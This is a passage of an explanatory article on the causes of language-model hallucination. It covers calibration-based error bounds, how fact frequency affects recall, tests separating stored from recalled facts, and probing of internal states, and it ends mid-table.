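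A grader therefore needs a rule for how much detail an answer must give. On SimpleQA, "sometime in autumn" would count as not attempted if the question asked for a date. Gekhman and colleagues avoided most, but not all, of this problem by excluding questions about places. For the B58, they counted "Volvo" as right although their reference answer was "Volvo Buses".

### From judging answers to producing them

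Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that a model that predicts text well should still produce some false statements, even under ideal conditions such as training text without mistakes. Kalai and colleagues later extended this result to models that are asked questions and can reply "I don't know". They start from the idea that a model that can't tell valid responses from wrong ones will also produce wrong ones.

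Their theorem concerns base models, which have gone through only the first stage of training, called pretraining. It turns the base model into a classifier and relates the classifier's mistakes to the model's own wrong answers:

1. For each question, divide the plausible responses into valid ones and errors. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 errors.
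2. Build a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are question-and-response pairs from the same source as the training text, all of them valid. The other half pair a question with one of its errors, picked uniformly at random.
3. Look up the probability that the model gives each response. Accept the response as valid if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and reject it otherwise. For birthdays, the threshold is 1/364. If questions have different numbers of errors, use the smallest number.
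4. Measure how often this rule gives the wrong verdict, and call the result err_iiv.

If err is the probability that the model itself produces an error, then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ.

Here V_c is the set of valid responses to question *c*, and E_c is the set of errors. The fraction is the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of errors for any question. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model and its training text.

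The proof treats the classifier's two possible mistakes separately. The classifier accepts a wrong date only if the model gives that date a probability above 1/364. The date makes up only half of 1/364 of the test items for that question, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

If the classifier rejects valid responses that make up 25% of the test, those responses make up 50% of the training text, because only half of the test comes from the training distribution. A calibrated model must produce responses at or below the threshold as often as they appear in the training text, here 50% of the time. Few of these can be valid, because each question has only two valid responses, and any valid response at or below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/364. The rest must be errors. The formula subtracts 2/364 for the valid responses and δ for any departure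 from calibration.

### Working through the birthdays

Take a model that recalls half of the birthdays in a test and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for the others. Assume that the training text always gives the date. The classifier makes no mistakes on the birthdays the model recalls. For the others, every date has probability 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. Right dates for these people make up a quarter of the test, and err_iiv is 0.25. The theorem then gives

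err ≥ 2 × 0.25 − 2/364 − δ ≈ 0.49 − δ.

In this example δ is zero, and the model's true error rate is half of 364/365, or 49.9%. The bound is very close to this rate because there are so many possible dates. The bound comes mainly from err_iiv, which reflects the missing birthdays, and the number of dates only determines how much to subtract.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the work, Vempala raises the obvious objection that a model could say "I don't know" every time and never be wrong. Suppose half of the responses in the training text give the date and half say "I don't know". A model that always declines gives every date a probability of zero, so the classifier rejects the correct dates, which make up a quarter of the test, and err_iiv is 0.25 as before. But all of this model's responses are above the threshold, compared with half of those in the training text. This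 poor calibration makes δ equal to 0.5 and puts the bound below zero, so the model can avoid errors.

### Why pretraining makes δ small

The responses to which the model gives a probability above the threshold make up some share of the training text and some share of the model's own output, and δ is the difference between these two shares. This is a weak test of calibration because it compares only two totals at a single threshold. Even a model that gave every possible text the same probability would pass with a δ of zero. The sum-of-squares calculation relies on the much stronger assumption that the probability of every candidate is correct.

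Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect a small δ after pretraining. Suppose responses above the threshold make up 70% of the model's output but only 60% of the training text. Scaling their probabilities down a little, and the others up so that the total remains 1, would reduce the average training penalty. The slope of the penalty with respect to this scaling is exactly δ in size, here 0.1. Whenever δ is not zero, a small adjustment of this kind lowers the penalty, so training should keep reducing δ. The argument depends on the model being flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment, and on training getting close to a point where small changes no longer help.

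As evidence, Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards preferred responses. The charts show ordinary calibration on questions with four options, so they support the argument only indirectly.

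The loss of calibration in later training also limits what the theorem can explain. People use chat assistants rather than base models, and the SimpleQA scores also come from assistants. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) expect models that have learned not to produce falsehoods to be poorly calibrated. Poor calibration means a large δ, which removes the lower bound on errors, so the theorem does not set a minimum error rate for an assistant. It explains why errors exist when later training begins, and Kalai and colleagues say they persist because tests reward guessing.

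### When there are only a few possible answers

The theorem gives no information about true-or-false questions. With only one possible error, the threshold is 1/1, and no probability can exceed 1. The classifier therefore rejects every response and is wrong on half of the test, whatever the model can recall. If "I don't know" is not an option, the formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/1 − 0 = 0.

For questions with exactly one valid response and at least *C* choices, Kalai and colleagues prove a different result. There is always some threshold *t*, not necessarily 1/|E|, for which

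err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/*C*) × err_iiv(*t*).

Neither δ nor the fraction appears in this formula. The proof picks the threshold at random between 0 and 1. A response with probability 0.3 then has a 30% chance of being above the threshold, so the classifier accepts each response exactly as often as the model would produce it. It rejects the right answer with probability err. If every question has *C* choices, the wrong answers share a total probability of err, and the classifier accepts a randomly chosen one with probability err/(*C* − 1). Each kind of item makes up half of the test, so the average misclassification rate is

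½ × err × (1 + 1/(*C* − 1)) = err × *C* / (2(*C* − 1)).

At least one threshold must have a misclassification rate no higher than this average. Rearranging gives the theorem.

A model that guesses blindly shows the difference between the two results. Its classifier is wrong half the time at any threshold, because all the answers have the same probability. Without "I don't know" as an option, the figures are as follows:

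| Possible answers | True error rate | General bound | Multiple-choice bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 66.7% | 75% |
| 365 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Under the multiple-choice formula, going from two choices to infinitely many at most doubles the guaranteed error rate for a given misclassification rate. Going from two to four already multiplies it by 1.5.

A model can fail even when there are few possible answers. Kalai and colleagues describe a trigram model, an older type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" each time. Since it can't use the first word, it must be wrong at least half the time on average. DeepSeek-V3 wrongly answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK".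 Few answers were plausible, but the model handles text in chunks longer than a letter. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its reasoning, got the count right.

### Assumptions and objections

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and that its questions follow the same distribution as those the model receives later. Kalai and colleagues accept that neither assumption is realistic, but they expect real models to make more errors as a result. That is plausible, since a model can repeat mistakes from its training text, but the theorem does not prove it.

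A more serious limitation is that the wrong answers in the Is-It-Valid test are chosen uniformly at random. Most such answers are easy to reject, while a model's actual mistakes tend to be plausible. If the Volvo question had 1,000 possible companies as answers, the threshold would be about 0.001. With Gemma's probabilities, the classifier would accept "Volvo" and wrongly accept "BMW", but "BMW" would make up only one in about 2,000 test items. The misclassification rate would therefore be close to zero, and so would the theorem's lower bound on errors. The bound would still be true, even though the model answers this question wrongly nearly every time. For this reason, Gekhman and colleagues took the wrong answers in their own study from the model's samples instead of choosing them uniformly.

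InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) points out that not everyone agrees on what a hallucination is. Some researchers use the word for any statement without a basis in the training text, whether or not it is false. Kalai and colleagues reply that their bound covers this definition too, because a false statement cannot have a basis in training text that is entirely true. Their theorem applies to any division of responses into valid and wrong, but it treats all errors alike, so a date that is one day off counts as much as one that is off by half a year.

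*Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound becomes uninformative once the training corpus is large enough, because its error term grows with the number of documents. Kalai and Vempala remove this dependence by adding an assumption about how regularly probability is distributed over facts. The later inequality has no term for corpus size, so this objection does not apply to it directly.

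The inequality also can't predict errors without an independent reason to expect misclassification, because err_iiv is calculated from the model's own probabilities. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues base that reason on how often each fact appears in the training text, and derive a bound from the share of facts that appear exactly once.

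## Why are rare facts answered wrongly more often?

A model can learn the rule for comparing numbers, so it can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 even if that comparison never appeared in its training text. But no rule gives a person's birthday, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. Einstein's birthday appears on thousands of pages, someone else's may appear only in an obituary, and most people's appear nowhere. The model can only guess the birthdays that the text leaves out, and it often fails to learn facts that the text states only a few times.

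### Estimating what the training text leaves out

In a text with ten statements about birthdays, four might give Einstein's, three Marie Curie's, and the other three those of private individuals who each appear once. Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new. His method divides the number of people who appear exactly once by the number of statements, which here gives 3/10, or 30%.

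If one of the ten statements is removed at random, the other nine will still mention the same person, such as Einstein or Curie, unless the statement was about one of the private individuals. The removed statement therefore concerns someone who appears nowhere else in the text three times in ten. A new statement from the same source should concern a new person about as often, which is why this works. Ten statements give only a rough estimate, but the typical error falls by about a factor of ten each time the number of statements grows a hundredfold.

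Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. It is the share of future statements whose facts are not in the text so far. The singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, estimates it. Singletons indicate how much else the text has left out, but they need not cause errors themselves, since a model could memorize all three private individuals' birthdays.

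### From missing facts to a minimum error rate

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala used Turing's estimate to work out how often a model must produce false statements. They considered an unprompted model trained on error-free documents that each contain at most one fact. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If real text often contains new stories like this, a model that imitates it well must produce new ones too. The training documents don't show which new stories are true, and nearly all the possible ones are false.

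With a probability of at least 99%, the share of false statements is then at least

MF − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*,

where MF is the singleton rate and *n* is the number of training documents. The formula requires all unseen statements to have, on average, the same chance of being true. The third term is negligible for lunches, because people could have eaten vastly more lunches than they did. But there are only 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so the term comes to 300/364, or 0.82. The formula therefore gives no minimum for birthdays unless the singleton rate is above 82%.

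Kalai and colleagues removed this weakness when they extended the result to questions in 2025. They assume that each question has one right answer, picked at random from the possible answers and independently of all other questions, and that there is only one way to write it. For any model trained on *N* examples, again with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

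Here sr is the singleton rate, excluding examples whose answer is "I don't know". The error rate err, the set of wrong answers E_c and the miscalibration δ are defined as in the more general bound based on Is-It-Valid.

Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 0.2. The second term is 2/364, or 0.005. With a million training examples, the third term is (35 + 82.9)/1,000, or 0.118, which leaves a minimum error rate of about 0.08 − δ. With 100 million examples, the third term shrinks to 0.015 and the minimum rises to about 0.18 − δ. With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

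Kalai and colleagues also prove that a perfectly calibrated model can come close to this minimum. Some training procedure produces such a model with an error rate of at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√*N*, where the subtracted term accounts for lucky guesses. With 100 million examples, this upper bound is 0.20. In the example, the calibrated model with the lowest error rate therefore gets between 18% and 20% of its answers wrong.

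The singleton rate of 20% is only an illustration. Kalai and Vempala give reasons why many facts could appear only once even in text from the whole web. Developers remove duplicates from training text, and minutes of public meetings contain details that nobody repeats elsewhere. In many collections with a few very common items and many rare ones, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows, so collecting more text of the same kind might not reduce the singleton rate.

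### Inference, wording and repetition

The theorem treats answers as random and independent, so it does not apply to facts that a model can infer from others, such as a nationality that a surname may suggest. It also assumes a single wording for each fact, but real text states the same birthday in many ways. Kalai and colleagues expect this variety to cause more errors, but they don't prove it. For chat assistants, later training can make δ so large that the bound no longer guarantees any errors.

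The bound is also close to zero for facts that nearly always appear more than once. Kalai and Vempala give references to published articles as an example, since even an article that nobody cites usually appears in several indexes and on its authors' web pages. Yet models are notorious for inventing references, and lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting court cases that a model had made up. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store all the references they have seen. Missing facts are therefore only part of the explanation for errors.

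### An experiment with controlled repetition

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on training sets whose singleton rate they could control. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year, taken from IMDb. Miao and Kearns gave each statement a random number of copies and drew 10,000 from the pool. They could lower the singleton rate by giving some statements very many copies. Each trained model then generated 10,000 statements.

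The share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton rate went from 0 to 100%. The bound allows error rates below the singleton rate because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. But changing the singleton rate also changed the number of different facts. If every statement in a set of 10,000 appears at least twice, the set has at most 5,000 different statements. Models trained on few singletons therefore had fewer films to mix up, which could explain part of the result.

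Miao and Kearns then trained four older language models, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name and six details, such as a birth date, a hometown and an employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, the models learned faster and wrote fewer false statements when the rate was low.

They also tried to reduce errors by repeating some of the examples. At a singleton rate of about 28%, they trained T5-small normally for two thirds of the time and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. The share of false statements in the model's freely written biographies fell by about 40%. In GPT-2, late repetition increased false statements, but repetition at the start of training reduced them by 8 to 10%.

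The 40% reduction is weak evidence of how well the model answers questions. When Miao and Kearns asked T5-small for details about a particular person, its accuracy barely changed after the repetition, while the accuracy of a normally trained model kept improving. Their explanation is that the repetition made the model more likely to write about facts it had already learned well. When the model answers a question, it can't choose which fact to write about.

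### How accuracy rises with frequency

Researchers can also count how often a fact appears in the training text of an existing model. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched for documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "Where was Dante born?" BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Only a third of the 300 documents the researchers checked contained enough information to answer the question, so out of ten documents, only three or four may state the fact.

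Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are harder for some reason other than rarity. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the documents that matched several hundred TriviaQA questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents. It changed little on questions that had lost only a few, because both models answered those badly. The second model had 30% less training text and was slightly worse overall, but this can hardly explain why accuracy fell so much more on some questions than on others. The experiment is good evidence that repetition itself improves recall.

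Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured a subject's popularity more easily, by counting views of its Wikipedia page. Their PopQA test has 14,000 questions. GPT-3 answered 35% of them correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Popularity mattered more for some kinds of question. Models named the right director more often for popular films than for obscure ones, but they often named the right country even for obscure subjects, probably by using clues in the subject's name.

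An average such as 35% doesn't show these differences. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare knowledge, describes this as a general problem with how researchers evaluate models.

### Recalling scholarly references

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models, most of them newer than BLOOM and GPT-3, to find out how model size and topic frequency together affect recall. They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The most common topic was energy, with 8.6 million works in OpenAlex, and the rarest was school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. They could not examine the models' training text, so they used the number of works as a stand-in for how often each topic appeared in it. All models without reasoning ran at temperature zero, so the main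 results concern greedy answers, not sampled ones.

The SourceVerify service looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, publication and identifier with the records it found, adding points for matches and subtracting them for contradictions. A language model scored whether the reference fitted the topic, and multiplying the two scores gave a quality score from 0 to 1. Smith co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it, so his four co-authors checked the service against human judgments without using his ratings. It matched the human judgments 94.4% of the time, and all of its mistakes were real papers that it had failed to confirm.

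For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, Smith and colleagues fitted the formula

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19).

*P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The 16 models are dense, which means that they use all their parameters for every token. The formula gives these scores:

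| Parameters | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.51 | 0.81 |

Making the model ten times larger raises the score as much as having about 1,600 times as many works on the topic. A topic with more works has both more papers and more mentions of each paper, so *S* is an imperfect measure of how often a model has seen a given fact. The models could also choose which papers to list, so they would probably do worse if asked about a particular paper.

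Smith and colleagues based the formula on the idea that a model stores more facts than it has dimensions, so the facts interfere with one another. Two random directions in a space of *n* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*n*, so quadrupling the number of dimensions halves the interference. Facts that appear often leave a stronger signal, and the model recalls a fact when its signal is stronger than the interference. The results fit this account, but Smith and colleagues chose the sigmoid partly for convenience and do not claim that the data rule out other curves.

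They distinguish three parts of the curve, which they call the floor, the ramp and the ceiling:

- On the floor, models fill in templates. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same book, Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B listed an author called Smith on every topic.
- On the ramp, quality rises steadily with the logarithms of size and frequency, and models often name a real paper but get some of its details wrong. The share of fully verified references was 30% for Llama with 8 billion parameters, 63% with 70 billion and 72% with 405 billion.
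- Near the ceiling, further gains are small. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.76 and 0.81. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, reached 0.85, so the other three may not have been at the limit.

### What size and frequency leave unexplained

The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in scores across the 384 combinations of model and topic (R² = 0.599). Size alone accounts for 42%, and frequency adds 18 percentage points. Smith and colleagues attribute the remaining 40% to other factors, such as differences in training. For example, Llama 3.1 scored 0.32 and Qwen3 scored 0.05, although both had 8 billion parameters. Smith and colleagues doubt that the scoring method is the cause, because counting only exact titles of real papers gave almost the same R², 0.604.

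Chance probably accounts for some of the rest, because each score is an average over no more than ten references. If each reference were scored as simply right or wrong, and half were right, an average of ten would have a standard error of about 0.16. In the middle of the curve, the scores differ from the formula with a standard deviation of about 0.18. Partial credit makes the random error smaller, but it could still explain much of the difference. Using more references per topic might therefore raise R² without any change in the models.

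The other 22 models include reasoning models, commercial models of unknown size, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Smith and colleagues left them out of the formula but checked whether each did better on topics with more works. Of all 38 models, 37 did, with a median rank correlation of 0.55. The exception was Grok 3, at −0.04.

Citations give more direct evidence about frequency, since each one is another mention of the same paper. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version. Larger models generally recalled less-cited papers, although Smith and colleagues could compare only ten models in this way.

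### Will larger models solve the problem?

Larger models recall more rare facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount for every tenfold increase in size, with an R² of 0.91. Newer models did hardly any better than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, too small to distinguish from zero.

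Li argues that better training can pack a skill such as reasoning into fewer parameters, but not facts that follow no pattern. Specifying one founding year out of about 500 possible years takes roughly 9 bits, however good the model is. The link between model size and accuracy may be weaker than the R² suggests, because Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which favors questions on which larger models do better.

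The largest models may have enough space to store rare facts. Li cites estimates that models store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Even at 2 bits, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could in theory hold about 350 billion founding years. But Li also cites an estimate that memorizing all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The models that Kandpal and colleagues studied trained on most of their text only about once, so a rare fact may need more repetition than it gets. Models also often store rare facts but fail to produce them when asked.

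The evidence also suggests that increasing model size alone improves recall of rare facts slowly. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, Mallen and colleagues found accuracies of 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 16% for one with 20 billion and 19% for GPT-3. Kandpal and colleagues saw steadier gains on rare facts, but estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who could read the relevant Wikipedia page. Because that estimate extends a straight line to more than five million times the size of the largest model they tested, it is a less reliable guide to the size future models will need than to how slowly BLOOM improved.

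Smith and colleagues' estimate for references is much lower. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. They estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Either size would be more than 20 times larger than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

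More training text may not help much. Kandpal and colleagues expect only small gains from five times as much text. They also found that five large text collections covered much the same facts, even though different groups had compiled them.

Even a larger model cannot learn an arbitrary fact that is missing from its training text, and the singleton bound applies to calibrated models of any size. Giving the model a document can help. When Mallen and colleagues added one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph to each question, a model with 2.7 billion parameters beat the much larger GPT-3 on the 4,000 least popular questions.

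## Does a wrong answer mean that the model lacks the fact?

A model that names the wrong bassist for a band may never have learned the right name, or may have learned it but failed to recall it. The wrong answer is the same in both cases, so researchers have looked for stored facts in other ways. They have shown models the text that originally surrounded a fact, examined models' internal computations, and trained models to answer better without showing them the facts in the test. All three approaches suggest that models have stored some of the facts they get wrong. The best models seem to store nearly all the Wikipedia facts in one test, while small models seem to lack many of the facts they get wrong.

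### Giving a model the original text

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues at Google Research introduced WikiProfile, a test with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. One of the facts is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Six of the ten questions decide whether a model has stored the fact and whether it can recall it:

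| Task | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The article, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | The same text with a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question, in two wordings | Only a question about who the bassist was | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question, in two wordings | Only a question about which band Paterson formed with the three others | Love and Money |

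The other four are multiple-choice versions of the direct and reverse questions. Thirteen models answered each question at temperature 1, eight times with thinking (writing out a reasoning trace before the answer) and eight times without. If *c* of the eight answers are right and *i* are wrong, the grade for the question is *c*/(*c* + *i*), and the model passes if the grade is above 0.5. Refusals and answers at a different level of detail count as neither right nor wrong.

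A model has encoded a fact, by Calderon and colleagues' definition, if it passes at least one of the two tasks that include the article text, without thinking. It knows the fact only if it passes all four short questions. These are some of the results, as percentages of all facts:

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking | Encoded but not known even with thinking |
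|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 13.0 |

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26–34% of all facts despite having encoded them, and with thinking they still failed on 11–12%. The paper's introduction gives 25–33% for the failures without thinking, but 26–34% matches the results for the individual models and Google's August 2026 summary of the paper.

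The likely reason for an error depends on the model. Nearly nine tenths of the facts that Gemini 3 Pro did not know even with thinking were ones it had encoded but failed to recall. For Gemma 3 1B, a model with one billion parameters, nearly nine tenths of the unknown facts were ones it had not encoded.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. This difference in criteria is enough to produce a gap between the share of facts encoded and the share known. Suppose a model passes each task and question with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It fails both encoding tasks with probability 0.1², so 99% of the facts count as encoded. It passes all four questions with probability 0.9⁴, so only 66% count as known. This gap is about as large as GPT-5's, although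 the hypothetical model does equally well with and without the article.

A model that can answer one wording of a question can usually answer another, so real results are not independent. If it always passed or failed all the tasks for a fact together, the definitions would create no gap. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between wordings, but this does not show that the model passes and fails them together, since it can have the same pass rate on two wordings and still fail on different facts.

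The strict rule roughly doubles GPT-5's rate of recall failure without thinking. Among the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%, but passed all four for only about 65%. If knowing a fact required only the direct questions, about 17% of encoded facts would count as recall failures, instead of 35%. Even the 17% figure relies on a stricter test for knowing than for encoding, since a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks but as known only if it passes both questions. In the example with independent tasks, that difference produces a gap of 18 points (99% against 81%).

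The fairest comparison would be between a question asked with the article text and the same question asked alone, because nothing else differs. The totals for encoded and known facts cannot replace that comparison, but they do show that the strongest models can nearly always produce the fact in at least one setting. This held when Calderon and colleagues raised the passing grade from 0.5 to 0.99. The definitions therefore make the number of recall failures more uncertain than the number of facts the models have stored.

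The article text could also help a model work out a fact it has not stored. Calderon and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to remove facts that were easy to guess from the text, which was typically about 100 words long. Gemma 3 1B passed the test on only 14% of the facts, so the text does not reveal most of the answers, but a stronger model could infer more from it.

WikiProfile also covers only Wikipedia, which was probably in every model's training text. Models presumably encode a smaller share of the facts that appear only in an obituary or the minutes of a meeting.

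### Rare facts and reversed questions

Models recall rare facts less often than common ones, but they may still store some of the rare facts they fail to recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. The gap between rare and popular facts was 5 percentage points for encoding and 21 for recall, and the other leading models showed a similar pattern.

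Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty with rare facts has shifted from storing them to recalling them. But the definitions of "encoded" and "known" could also produce much of this pattern. If the probability of passing each task independently fell from 0.96 for popular facts to 0.88 for rare ones, the share of encoded facts would fall only from 99.8% to 98.6%, while the share of known facts would fall from 85% to 60%. A moderate loss of accuracy on every task would then look like a problem with recall alone.

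Recall also depends on the order of the names. A model that has learned "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A. Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse in 2024. In WikiProfile, the direct question asks for the name that came second in the article, and the reverse question asks for the one that came first. Twelve of the 13 models recalled fewer facts in the reverse direction. The larger models failed only the reverse questions for 40–50% of the facts they did not know.

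The gap disappeared when the models could choose from four options. Nine models did better on reverse multiple-choice questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that models associate the names in both directions but have trouble producing the one that came first.

Another explanation for the multiple-choice results is that, when Love and Money is among the options, a model can recall that band's bassist and check the name against the one in the question. It would then be using the association in the direction it learned. The results are therefore good evidence that the model has stored the fact, but weaker evidence that it has stored it in both directions. Either way, someone who gets no answer about Bobby Paterson's band might do better by naming a few candidate bands and asking who played bass in each.

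### Looking inside the model

As a model reads text, it represents what it has read as a long list of numbers, called its internal state. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues tested whether this state contains information about right answers that the model does not give. They used the approximately 1,700 questions described earlier, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 1,000 sampled answers to each question.

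Gekhman and colleagues then trained a classifier for each model to tell right answers from wrong ones. The classifier receives the model's internal state, a list of numbers, after the model has read a question and a possible answer. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the answer is right. The researchers set the weights using about 2,000 separate questions, mostly ones the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. They used the correct greedy answer as an example of a right answer and an incorrect sample as an example of a wrong one.

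The classifier was judged by how often it scored a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question. The question about the Volvo B58 had two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. Gemma's own probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs. When Gemma was asked whether each answer was true, its probability of replying "True" ranked the right answer higher in five. The classifier ordered all eight pairs correctly and gave its highest score to "Volvo Buses", which Gemma had never produced in 1,000 samples.

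On average across the three models, the classifier ordered 40% more pairs correctly than the best score based on the model's output probabilities. A rise from 50% to 70% of pairs, for example, would be a 40% gain. The average gain was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so the amount of hidden information seems to vary a lot between models.

On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. For these questions, Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to the list and scored it in the same way. On 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked this never-sampled answer above every wrong one. The share was 7.2% under a stricter rule that also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%. Luck is an unlikely explanation when the list is long, because a random ordering of 100 distinct answers, for example, would put the right one first only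 1% of the time.

These figures also suggest a limit to how much the models had stored. The right answer ranked first on only about one in six of the questions that a model never answered correctly. On the rest, the model may have stored part of the fact or none of it.

### What a classifier can prove

The classifier is too simple to have memorized the facts itself, and Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of its training questions. It must therefore distinguish "Volvo Buses" from "BMW" using the model's internal state or general patterns in what right answers look like.

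The main weakness is that the classifier could rely on general patterns instead of information about the specific fact. The added answer comes from the database Wikidata and always names something that exists, while some of the model's wrong answers may be garbled or invented names. A classifier could learn to prefer the names of real authors, for instance, without any information about who wrote the book. Adding other real authors whom the model had never suggested would test this explanation. The classifier's training makes the problem somewhat less likely, since its wrong examples also came from the model's samples and probably included many real people and companies.

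Another possible bias would have weakened the result. The correct answers in the training data were greedy answers, so the classifier could have learned to favor answers that the model is likely to produce. This would lower the ranking of never-sampled answers, yet one still ranked first on 9% of the questions.

Even a perfect classifier would show only that someone can read the information from the model's internal state. The model might not use that information when it answers. Recognizing an answer is also easier than producing it, just as a person may recognize a name on a list without being able to recall it.

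The practical gain was small. Greedy answers were right 21.2% of the time, and the answer the classifier ranked highest among the 1,000 samples was right 23.7% of the time. The classifier missed many right answers that had been sampled, since perfect selection would have reached 44.3%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to the samples wherever the model had not produced it, the classifier's accuracy rose to 32.0%, but a user can't obtain that gain without already knowing the right answer.

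### Training without new facts

If training on some questions improves a model's answers to questions about different facts, the model probably already stored some of those facts but failed to recall them. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested this using reinforcement learning on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which they told to answer directly, without thinking.

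For each training question, the model gives several answers. Another model, Qwen2.5 72B, compares each answer with the reference answer and assigns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The model being trained never sees the reference answer, so it can learn only from right answers that it produces itself.

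Yang and colleagues searched for test questions that resembled training questions and used a language model to remove those about the same fact. The accuracy of greedy answers before and after training, in percent, was as follows:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
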